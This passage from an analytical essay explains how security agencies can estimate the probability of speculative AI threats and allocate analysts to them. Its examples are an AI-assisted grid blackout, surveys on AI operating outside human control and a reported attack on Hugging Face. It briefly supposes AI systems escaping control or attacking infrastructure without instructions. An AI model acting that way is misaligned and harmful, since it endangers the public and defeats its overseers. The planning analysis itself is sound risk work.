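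The analyst also looks for shocks that could speed up a pathway. The manual suggests considering natural disasters, the sudden illness of a leader, and economic or political crises. A war over Taiwan, for instance, might lead a government that had only been collecting cyber weapons to use them. Such shocks are hard for one person to think of, so the manual advises brainstorming with colleagues who have different kinds of experience.

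For each pathway, the analyst then lists signs that it has begun. Signs of the theft pathway might include break-ins at AI companies and a foreign government's sudden purchase of the chips needed to run a large model. Finally, the analyst identifies anything that could prevent the outcome or reduce its harm, such as manual controls at substations. Someone then has to review the list of signs regularly, because people usually file a paper on an unlikely threat and forget it.

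The US Army's online journal War Room describes a close relative, "What If" analysis, and says that one advantage is that it directs attention to the signs that would precede an event rather than to its consequences. Either technique is therefore a good way to describe a threat, but neither gives a probability. *Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique* (2022), an article in the CIA's journal, likewise says that What If papers broaden officials' view of what might happen, but that officials sometimes need to know how likely an event is, such as a Russian invasion of Ukraine.

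### Multiplying the steps

The simplest way to estimate a pathway's probability is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) includes this among its basic methods and calls it event trees. Suppose an analyst chooses the figures in the second column for the blackout.

| Step, within one year | Estimate | Every step doubled | Every step halved |
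| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capability exists | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| A hostile government obtains it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| That government uses it | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| The defences fail | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| All four happen | 0.5% | 8% | about 0.03% |

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The 0.2 is the chance that a hostile government obtains the system if it exists, and the 0.1 is the chance that defences fail against an attacker who is using it. An analyst who instead used the rate at which grid defences fail against ordinary hackers would get the wrong answer, probably one that was too low.

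The estimate of 0.5% is one chance in 200. But nobody could show that the 0.2 is more accurate than 0.1 or 0.4, and if every step is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 16. Because the error could go either way, the top of the range is 256 times the bottom.

The extremes deserve more weight if the errors are related. If each step is equally likely to be double or half the estimate, and the errors are independent, six of the 16 equally likely combinations give 0.5% and only one gives 8%. But the errors probably aren't independent. An analyst who underestimates how fast AI is improving will set the probability of the first step too low, and most likely that of the last step too, because a stronger system is also harder to stop.

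Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied this kind of reasoning to catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. His best estimate was about 1.6%, but his main point was that averages are misleading when the uncertainty about the steps spans several orders of magnitude. A few combinations in which everything goes badly pull the average above the figure that most combinations give. So the analyst should report the range along with the 0.5%, and say which steps account for that range.

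Multiplying the probabilities of a threat's steps can also mislead if each estimate ignores the success of earlier steps, and a range won't reveal this error. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50%. Anyone can make a threat look negligible by splitting it into enough steps. For example, ten steps at 70% each give a total probability under 3%, even though 70% seems generous for each step.

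The opposite mistake is to treat the probability of one pathway as the probability of the disaster. The 0.5% covers only a hostile government that obtains one kind of system. It leaves out criminals, a disgruntled engineer and an AI system that attacks the grid without instructions. If there were ten independent pathways, each with a probability of 0.5%, the chance of at least one blackout would be almost 5%.

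People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In a 1970s experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed about half the branches, people should have moved a lot of probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a little. Experienced mechanics did much the same.

These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. An analyst can guard against the first by using few steps and asking at each one, "If all the earlier steps had happened, would I still give this estimate?" The best guard against the second is to ask people from other teams to suggest pathways before anyone multiplies the probabilities.

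### What the surveys and tests measure

A planner can look for outside evidence for figures like these, and a good deal of it has appeared in 2026. This evidence covers both what AI can do and the harm it might cause, which are easy to confuse.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 security professionals, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The median estimate for the arrival of AGI-like systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032. The median probability respondents gave that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

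These numbers are high and come from people who know how government works, so they deserve attention, but also caution. The institute recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and the people who accepted were probably more worried about AI than those who didn't. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. The work was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 organised a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

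It is also hard to know what respondents meant by "outside human control". A loose reading would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed six days after the survey closed, and on that reading the right answer was close to 100%. A strict reading would cover only cases where people lose control and can't get it back. The estimates may range from 15% to 75% as much because respondents read the question differently as because they disagreed about AI.

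Respondents gave lower probabilities for harm. Twenty-six percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher, and a majority put the probability of extinction within 50 years below 1%. So the same people can think loss of control is quite likely without thinking mass death is.

Of the 56 survey respondents who gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they find acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. They are called a majority of respondents in the survey's foreword, but they number about 34, fewer than a third of the whole sample. Many others said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

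The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the April and May round, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

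The panel's 2050 date for AGI is at least 15 years later than the security professionals' 2032, and much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. To count as AGI under the panel's definition, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

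Panellists were also predicting when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from predicting when it will exist. An update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute had to revise its account of an earlier question after readers objected that it had treated predictions about panellists' future votes as probabilities of the outcome itself.

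Dangerous capabilities may arrive well before AGI, and a country could have AGI for years without anyone using it for an attack, so neither date can be treated as an estimate of when a threat will arise.

### Measuring capability directly

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, tests models' capabilities rather than asking for opinions about them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

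The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about six and a half months over the whole period of measurement. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

At the new rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. An analyst who assigned a probability of 0.5 to "the capability exists" last winter needs to revisit it, and an agency that revises its estimates once a year will often be working with outdated ones. The forecasting panel has also had trouble keeping up. When its spring survey opened, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's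 Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

We can still infer little about danger from time horizons. Most of the tasks involve software, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people too readily take progress on them as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. More fundamentally, Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each step represents the same improvement, so a doubling on METR's chart need not mean a doubling of anything a security agency cares about. The tests have also lagged behind the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less.

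In the grid example, METR's work is good evidence about the first step, some evidence about the last, and no evidence about whether a hostile government would use the system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk comes closer to what a planner needs, because it connects a capability to a harm. In 2025 the institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic and how certain AI abilities would change it. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4%.

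Most of the experts had thought that AI wouldn't reach that level on the test until after 2030, but it did so in early 2025. If they meant what they said, they should now believe the higher figure, except where governments and companies have adopted the safeguards. These figures are still judgements, since nobody has observed a fivefold rise in epidemics. But the question specifies a harm, a capability and a period, separates beliefs about the technology from beliefs about its consequences, and shows which measures might help. METR (2025) and the institute tried something similar for AI that speeds up AI research, in a pilot with only eight experts and ten superforecasters.

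### Whether anyone should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

A forecaster can estimate a threat's probability by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases, and proposed substitutes such as the industrial revolution or the extinction of animals give no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a trusted model of the world. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts and some physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but there is no equivalent theory for AI.

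That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about existential risks, but few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure very close to zero.

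Track records can't show which forecaster is right about very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and another gives the same forecasts except that he never goes below 1%. The second forecaster will call a one-in-a-million disaster 10,000 times more likely than it is. But the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and on those the difference in their scores is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart by one common scoring method, and a trillion by another.

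This is a strong argument against quoting "a 3% chance of extinction" as if somebody had measured it. But good forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts of AI test scores for June 2025. AI had improved faster than expected, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more than the AI experts had. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, if they had to trust either, and this result makes that preference harder to defend.

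The argument is much weaker for a threat like the blackout. Hackers working for Russia cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 and attacked the grid again a year later, so there is some record of governments doing this. Testers can check whether a model can break into a copy of a grid's control system. Analysts can count thefts from AI companies and measure how many months pass before a freely available model matches the best private one. Engineers can test their own defences by attacking them. These methods produce something better than a guess, though each leaves plenty of room for error and attackers, unlike asteroids, change their behaviour.

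Many threats fall between the blackout and extinction. Analysts estimating the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic can draw on a thin record of human-caused outbreaks and perhaps a few measurable steps. They have almost nothing to draw on for a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of similar cases is a matter of degree, so it makes sense to trust an estimate less the further the threat is from anything that has happened.

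Their standard of proof also suits a different kind of decision. They worry about governments restricting people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of AI models, based on a probability estimate that nobody can justify to the people affected. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts. An agency that assigns two analysts to a threat doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, so although it still owes taxpayers a justification, a weaker one is enough.

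An agency makes a judgement about a threat's probability and harm even if nobody writes it down. If it has ten analysts and assigns none of them to a threat, it has treated that threat as less important than the subjects they are working on. That may be right, but a written figure at least allows a colleague to disagree with it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to the essay, adds that written probabilities let people see over time who has been right about AI.

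Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would still help if the risk were negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that the policies should help in that case too. This seems right. To follow this advice, an agency has to decide what the range is, which requires some numbers.

They are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, but warn that the way a milestone is defined can make the forecast meaningless. Their example is a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast stood at 96%, which sounds momentous, but the test was performance in graduate exams.

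### Putting a small probability into words

Intelligence reports mostly express probability in words, and readers interpret those words very differently. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

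Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis across the American agencies, now ties the words to numbers.

| Term in the directive | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

An "unlikely" event on this scale can have a 45% chance, which is much higher than most people would guess. The scale goes no lower than 1%, so it has no term for the blackout at 0.5%. An analyst would probably write "remote", a minister would take that to mean the threat can be ignored, and neither could tell from the word whether the probability was 0.5%, 4% or one in a million. British agencies use a similar scale, on which "remote chance" means anything up to 5%.

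For most intelligence questions, nobody needs to distinguish a 1% chance of a coup from a 0.1% chance. The difference matters a lot when the harm is large enough that either figure might justify some work. In those cases the analyst should put a number next to the word describing the probability, preferably as odds ("about 1 in 200"), which are easier to picture than a fraction of a percent.

The directive also requires analysts to keep probability and confidence separate. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have almost no confidence in an estimate that a capability has a 50% chance of existing by next December. Confidence in estimates about speculative AI threats will usually be low, and readers should know that before they see the figure. Another American standard, as summarised in War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, requires analysts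 to give at least one plausible alternative to every major conclusion, partly to alert decision-makers to unlikely events with a high impact. Analysts must also identify signs that would make the alternative more likely. They can therefore include an unlikely AI threat in an ordinary report as the alternative, without writing a separate paper.

### How a good story changes the estimate

Scenario work has the side effect of making an event feel more likely once people have imagined in detail how it might happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second event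 can't be more likely than the first, because it also requires relations to be broken off. But the average answer was 0.14% for the break in relations alone and 0.47% when the invasion was included.

High-Impact/Low-Probability Analysis produces detailed stories about how an unlikely event could happen. Each detail an analyst adds, such as how the spies got in, which war provoked the attack or where the grid failed, makes the scenario more convincing but less probable. It is better for someone else to estimate the probability, or at least for the analyst to write down a figure before developing the scenario and explain any large change afterwards.

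People's estimates also tend to stay close to the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although they knew the wheel was irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the medians from the 2022 tournament will anchor later forecasts of extinction, which may then converge without new evidence. An analyst who has just read that security professionals put loss of control at 33% is unlikely to write down 1%. The first senior person to speak in a meeting can have the same effect, so analysts should write down their own figures before the discussion.

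People also judge an event as more probable when examples come to mind easily, an effect called availability. Since the summer of 2026, it has probably inflated estimates of threats that resemble the attack on Hugging Face, which was in the news for weeks. It also makes a threat with no famous example seem unlikely, even when the evidence for it is good.

The habits of intelligence work add to that second problem. *Limits of Prediction*, another article in the CIA's journal, points out that analysts are good at extending past behaviour into the future, and are right so often that they become too confident that things will go on as before and miss sudden changes. A CIA paper on warning adds that analysts also fear raising false alarms, upsetting the group's consensus and annoying superiors. An analyst who has privately concluded that the blackout has a probability of 8% may well write "remote"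 and move on to another subject to avoid being teased by colleagues.

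## Working out what an hour of planning is worth

Once an agency has a rough probability for each threat, it can assign analysts using a simple rule based on marginal value. This works better than giving the most analysts to the threat with the largest expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by its harm.

### The rule

Let p be the probability of a threat and D the harm it would do, so that the expected loss without any planning is p × D. Let a be the number of analyst-years the agency spends on the threat, and r(a) the fraction of the harm that this work averts, either by making the event less likely or by making it less damaging. All the work together is worth p × D × r(a). The next analyst-year is worth

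p × D × r′(a),

where r′(a) is the extra fraction of the harm that one more analyst-year averts. (In calculus, it is the slope of r at a.)

An agency with a fixed number of analysts does best when it can't gain by moving any of them. If one more analyst-year is worth $5 million on hacking and $2 million on smuggling, someone should move from smuggling to hacking. Each move usually narrows the gap, because people tend to do the most useful work first. The agency should stop when the gap has closed. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) gives an example of how quickly returns can fall. In a study of shopping-centre security, a cheap scheme for reporting suspicious packages cut the risk by 60%, while costly and inconvenient bag searches at the entrances cut it by only 15%.

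The first hours of planning for a threat don't always achieve the most. One analyst may achieve almost nothing on a threat that takes both a power engineer and an AI specialist to understand. In that case the agency should compare what the whole team would achieve with what its members would achieve elsewhere.

The US Department of Homeland Security has made a stranger mistake than ranking threats by p × D. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reports that the department often scored possible terrorist targets out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 and rank far above one that terrorists were certain to attack, which could score little more than 20.

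The rule treats a loss of $1 trillion as exactly a thousand times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends this "risk-neutral" approach for federal programmes. Some people think one national disaster is worse than a thousand smaller ones with the same total cost, but they can still use the rule if they enter a larger D. A study for the homeland security department similarly proposed counting each death from terrorism as twice as costly as an ordinary death.

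### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. That includes the 0.5% for an AI-assisted blackout, which came from multiplying four made-up steps.

Suppose an agency has to divide its analysts between the blackout and ordinary ransomware attacks on hospitals and utilities. There is an 80% chance that ransomware will do $5 billion of harm in the next year. Plenty of analysts already work on it, so one more would avert only 0.05% of the harm. An extra analyst-year on ransomware is therefore worth 0.8 × $5 billion × 0.0005, or $2 million. If that figure stays the same when a few people join or leave the ransomware team, it is the opportunity cost of each analyst-year spent on the blackout.

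The blackout has a probability of 0.5% and would do $1 trillion of harm, which is probably generous for a week without power. The fraction of the harm that planning averts is

r(a) = 0.01 × (1 − e^(−a/10)).

This means planning can never avert more than 1% of the harm, however many people do it. The first ten analysts achieve just under two-thirds of that, and each is about 10% less useful than the one before. The slope, r′(a), is 0.001 × e^(−a/10), so it starts at 0.1% of the harm. For the blackout, the first analyst-year is worth 0.005 × $1 trillion × 0.001, or $5 million. (The more exact figure is $4.8 million, because the value falls slightly during the year.) If an analyst works 1,800 hours a year, an hour of planning is worth about $2,800 on the blackout and $1,100 on ransomware.

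The value of another analyst-year on the blackout falls to $2 million when 5 × e^(−a/10) = 2, which gives a = 10 × ln 2.5, or about 9. So the agency should put nine analysts on the blackout and leave everyone else on ransomware. The nine avert about $30 million of expected loss, about $12 million more than the $18 million they would have averted on ransomware.

An agency that looked only at p × D would get a very different answer. The expected loss is $5 billion for the blackout and $4 billion for ransomware, so if it divided 100 analysts in proportion, it would assign 56 to the blackout. The 56th analyst would avert about $20,000 of harm, a hundredth of what the same person could avert by working on ransomware.

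The first analyst-year on the blackout breaks even when p is 0.2%, where it is worth $2 million. Below that probability, the agency should assign nobody to the blackout, even though the harm would still be $1 trillion.

| Probability of the blackout | Value of the first analyst-year | Best number of analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03% | $0.3 million | None |
| 0.05% | $0.5 million | None |
| 0.2% | $2 million | None (break-even) |
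| 0.5% | $5 million | 9 |
| 1% | $10 million | 16 |
| 8% | $80 million | 37 |

The top and bottom rows come from halving or doubling the estimate for every step, and they range from no analysts to 37. Above the break-even probability, though, the best number of analysts changes much more slowly than the probability. Each doubling of p adds about seven people, and a sixteenfold rise from 0.5% to 8% only quadruples the team. An agency that is fairly sure a threat is above break-even therefore doesn't need a very good estimate to choose a sensible team size, but near break-even a small error can change whether it should assign anyone at all.

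Suppose the probability is 0.5%, but the threat is ten times harder to reduce, so that planning can avert at most 0.1% of the harm. The first analyst-year is then worth $0.5 million, and the best number of analysts is zero. Cutting the probability tenfold instead, to 0.05%, would give the same result, because the rule multiplies p by r′(a).

People who argue about AI threats tend to spend far more effort on p than on r. A sceptic could accept the security professionals' 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years and still refuse to assign anyone to the threat, arguing that nobody knows what an analyst could do about it. Someone who wants a team for an unlikely threat could help their case as much by showing that a plan would work as by finding evidence that the threat is more likely.

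The same arithmetic applies to ministers. Suppose a minister's hour on likelier threats is worth twenty times an analyst's, but an hour of the minister's time would do no more about the blackout than an hour of an analyst's. The break-even probability for the minister's time is then 4%. An agency could reasonably put nine analysts on the blackout and never raise it with the minister.

### Finding out before building

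The 0.5% could be an average of two very different possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true probability is 4.1%, because AI is improving as fast as the most worried analysts think, and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. The average is 0.5%, so an agency that can't find out more should still assign nine analysts. But it would assign a different number if it knew which figure was right.

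| Net gain over leaving everyone on ransomware | If p is 4.1% | If p is 0.1% | On average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine analysts either way | $225 million | −$12 million | $12 million |
| The best number for each case | $330 million (30 analysts) | $0 (no analysts) | $33 million |

Knowing how serious the threat is would raise the average gain from about $12 million to about $33 million, so that knowledge is worth about $21 million. Roughly half of that comes from not wasting nine people on a threat that is below break-even, and the other half from having thirty people instead of nine when the threat is serious. Since an analyst-year is worth $2 million elsewhere, the agency should be willing to spend up to ten analyst-years on finding out how serious the threat is, slightly more than it would spend on planning.

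No agency can buy perfect knowledge, but suppose it can run a test that gives the right answer four times in five, whichever figure is true. If the test points to 4.1%, the agency should assign 19 analysts. It should revise its estimate only to about 1.3%, because most such results will be false alarms. If the test points to 0.1%, it should assign no analysts. The test is worth about $8 million, or four analyst-years. That is much less than the value of perfect knowledge, but still a lot for a few months of work, such as checking whether the best AI models can break into a copy of a grid's control system.

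The main economic argument for watching a threat before building defences against it is that watching takes only a few people, whose mistakes cost little, and can save the agency from building something useless. If the agency builds an expensive defence and the threat turns out to be negligible, it can't recover most of the money and time it spent.

Learning the true probability is valuable only if the answer could change the decision and arrives in time to act on. If the agency knew that the probability was either 0.05% or 0.15%, finding out which would be worth nothing, because it should assign nobody in either case. The $21 million is the value if the agency learns the truth at the start of the year and has thirty useful analysts immediately. If training them takes two years and the capability could appear in one, much of that value is lost. How much capacity the agency should build before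 the evidence comes in therefore depends on how much warning it expects.

Agencies sometimes decline to gather information even when it would cost little. Mueller and Stewart describe how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, asked the Department of Homeland Security for a full study of the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. They estimate that the study would have taken a few skilled analysts between a few months and a year. The department agreed that the study would better inform Congress, but declined because of the burden on its resources. Scanning every container would have been extremely costly, so even a small chance of changing the decision would have justified the cost of the study.

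### Calculations with real threats

Several researchers have tried to put numbers into this kind of calculation. Their methods can be applied to analysts' time, but their answers don't carry over directly because they deal with money and whole countries.

Richard Posner, an American judge and law professor, made an early attempt at this in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book, Posner chose four risks: asteroid impacts, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism, and a particle accelerator accident that turns the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. He believed that cost-benefit analysis could help with all four, even where the probabilities were little better than informed speculation, and concluded that governments should do substantially more about them. He set aside superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific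 progress.

Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, according to a critic in Mises Daily who is hostile to his whole method. The critic thinks the figure unintentionally shows that the method is absurd. If anything, the figure is low, because it works out at less than $100,000 for each person alive at the time, about a hundredth of what American regulators will typically pay to save one life.

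The accelerator is an unusual case in which p × D is the right calculation, because switching the machine off would remove the whole risk. But p is hard to estimate. Two teams of physicists tried to find an upper limit for it by noting, for instance, that cosmic rays have never destroyed the Moon. Parson reports that their limits ranged from 1 in 500 billion a year to 1 in 50,000 a year, depending on the assumptions. Multiplying those limits by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of between $1,200 and $12 billion a year. The Harvard Crimson expressed the risk in Posner's book as 600 expected deaths over a decade, and when it asked Harvard's experimental physicists whether his calculation was on target, they unanimously said no.

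Parson finds Posner's conclusions persuasive, but says that they depend on separate arguments about each risk and that Posner applies his general method thinly and unevenly. That seems fair, because when the harm is the end of the world, the answer depends almost entirely on which tiny probability the analyst picks, and multiplying it by the harm doesn't help the analyst pick it.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid part of this problem by estimating how much a set of policies would reduce the probability. They consider a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate a chance of about 1.85% per decade that one of these kills at least five billion people. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower that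 chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A cut of that size would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years because the benefit may come late. That gives $646 billion, well above the cost, even though it leaves out the benefits to foreigners and to the long-term future of humanity. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and the benefits would then be more than five times the cost. If they also use a mid-range value for a life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

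Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the important one, that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, is hard to check. With cautious values for the other figures, the package would need to lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. To show that 0.1 is plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Many readers will agree that it would, but that is still a guess.

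The calculation is also less informative about AI than it seems. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Whether the whole package passes a cost-benefit test therefore doesn't show whether the AI part is worth funding. An agency deciding whether to assign people to an AI threat needs a separate estimate for that work.

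The economist Charles Jones considers AI on its own in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. He argues that if AI poses a similar danger, it may justify similar spending.

His model works like the blackout example. Part of the risk cannot be removed, and spending reduces the rest quickly at first and then more slowly. In his main version, there is a one-time 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If each life is worth $10 million and future generations are given no value, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk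 is 0.5% instead, the best level is 8.3%.

These figures are several times what the United States spends on its armed forces. Jones knows his inputs are uncertain, so he also ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The average result was 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs the result was at least 1%, but in 33% it was zero.

Jones also works out when the best amount to spend is zero, which is more useful to a planner than the average. Spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by the expected value of the lives at stake is greater than one. This is the break-even condition from the blackout example, applied to a whole economy. The product is about three in his main version, but it would fall below one if the risk were ten times smaller or the spending five times less effective.

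That makes Jones's result more fragile than his headline suggests. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%, or about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly. At that level, the best amount to spend in the main version of Jones's model is zero. The AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, which would still justify some spending. There is also no evidence about how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk. Jones lets the effectiveness vary from nothing to almost total, and if it is near the bottom of that range, the estimate of the risk hardly matters.

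### The sceptics' calculation

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have used break-even analysis to argue that the United States spends far too much on counterterrorism. They calculate how many attacks the spending would have to prevent to be worth its cost, and then ask whether that number is plausible, without estimating the probability of an attack.

In a 2011 article, Mueller and Stewart estimate that the attacks of September 11, 2001 led American governments to spend an extra $75 billion a year on domestic security. They assume that this money cut the risk by 45%, on top of the 50% that older measures and a more alert public had already achieved. The spending would then break even if terrorists would otherwise have carried out 1,667 attacks a year that each did $100 million of damage, roughly what they think a successful car bomb in Times Square might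 have done. It would also break even if terrorists would otherwise have set off a nuclear bomb in New York, at a cost of $5 trillion, about once every thirty years.

In a 2014 article, Mueller and Stewart change some of the assumptions and get a similar answer. The extra spending would have to avert 150 attacks a year like the Boston Marathon bombing, or one on the scale of September 11 about every three years. For comparison, they count 54 cases since 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, and 19 deaths over twelve years.

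This is good evidence that a country can overspend badly on a frightening threat, even one that has already killed thousands of people. It supports the sceptics' worry that a speculative AI threat could attract a budget that nobody compares with the harm it averts. Mueller and Stewart also illustrate the opportunity cost, citing an estimate that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition in poor countries would save more than 1.5 million lives.

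But their method can also justify spending. In the 2014 article, they calculate that the FBI's counterterrorism budget of about $3 billion would be justified if it prevented one attack like September 11 every sixty years, assuming that the FBI's work reduces the risk by 90%. They accept that some people will find that plausible. The federal air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's work, but Mueller and Stewart think they hardly reduce the risk. So the first few billion dollars may have been good value, even though the extra $75 billion as a whole was not. Similarly, assigning nine analysts to the blackout can be a good use of people even if 56 would be far too many.

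Mueller and Stewart also observe that anyone seriously worried about a nuclear bomb should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on general protection. Likewise, an agency that fears loss of control should be suspicious if someone uses that fear to justify a large budget for something else, such as buying more military AI.

Break-even analysis suits speculative threats because nobody has to defend a probability before starting. "Do we believe the chance is at least one in 500?" is easier to answer than "What is the chance?" But the method works better for terrorism than for AI. Mueller and Stewart can compare their break-even figures with decades of attacks, whereas an agency that learns an AI threat needs a one in 500 chance to justify an analyst may have no record to compare that figure with. The comparison is even harder when the break-even figure is one in a million.

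### Why threats can't be judged one at a time

Posner, Shulman and Thornley, and Jones all recommend acting when the benefit exceeds the cost. This test works for a single threat but can fail when a country faces several. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) prove that it may be best not to prevent some disasters, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own.

In their simplest example, two disasters are each certain to halve consumption at some future date unless society prevents them. Society would give up to 40% of its consumption, from now on, to prevent either one alone. To prevent both, it would give up 60% rather than 80%, because people who have already made a large sacrifice feel each further loss more.

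Suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Society would give up 40% to prevent either one alone, so each passes the test when taken separately. But after paying to prevent one, society would give up only about 33% of what is left to prevent the other, which would still cost 35%. So it should prevent exactly one, although preventing both would be better than preventing neither.

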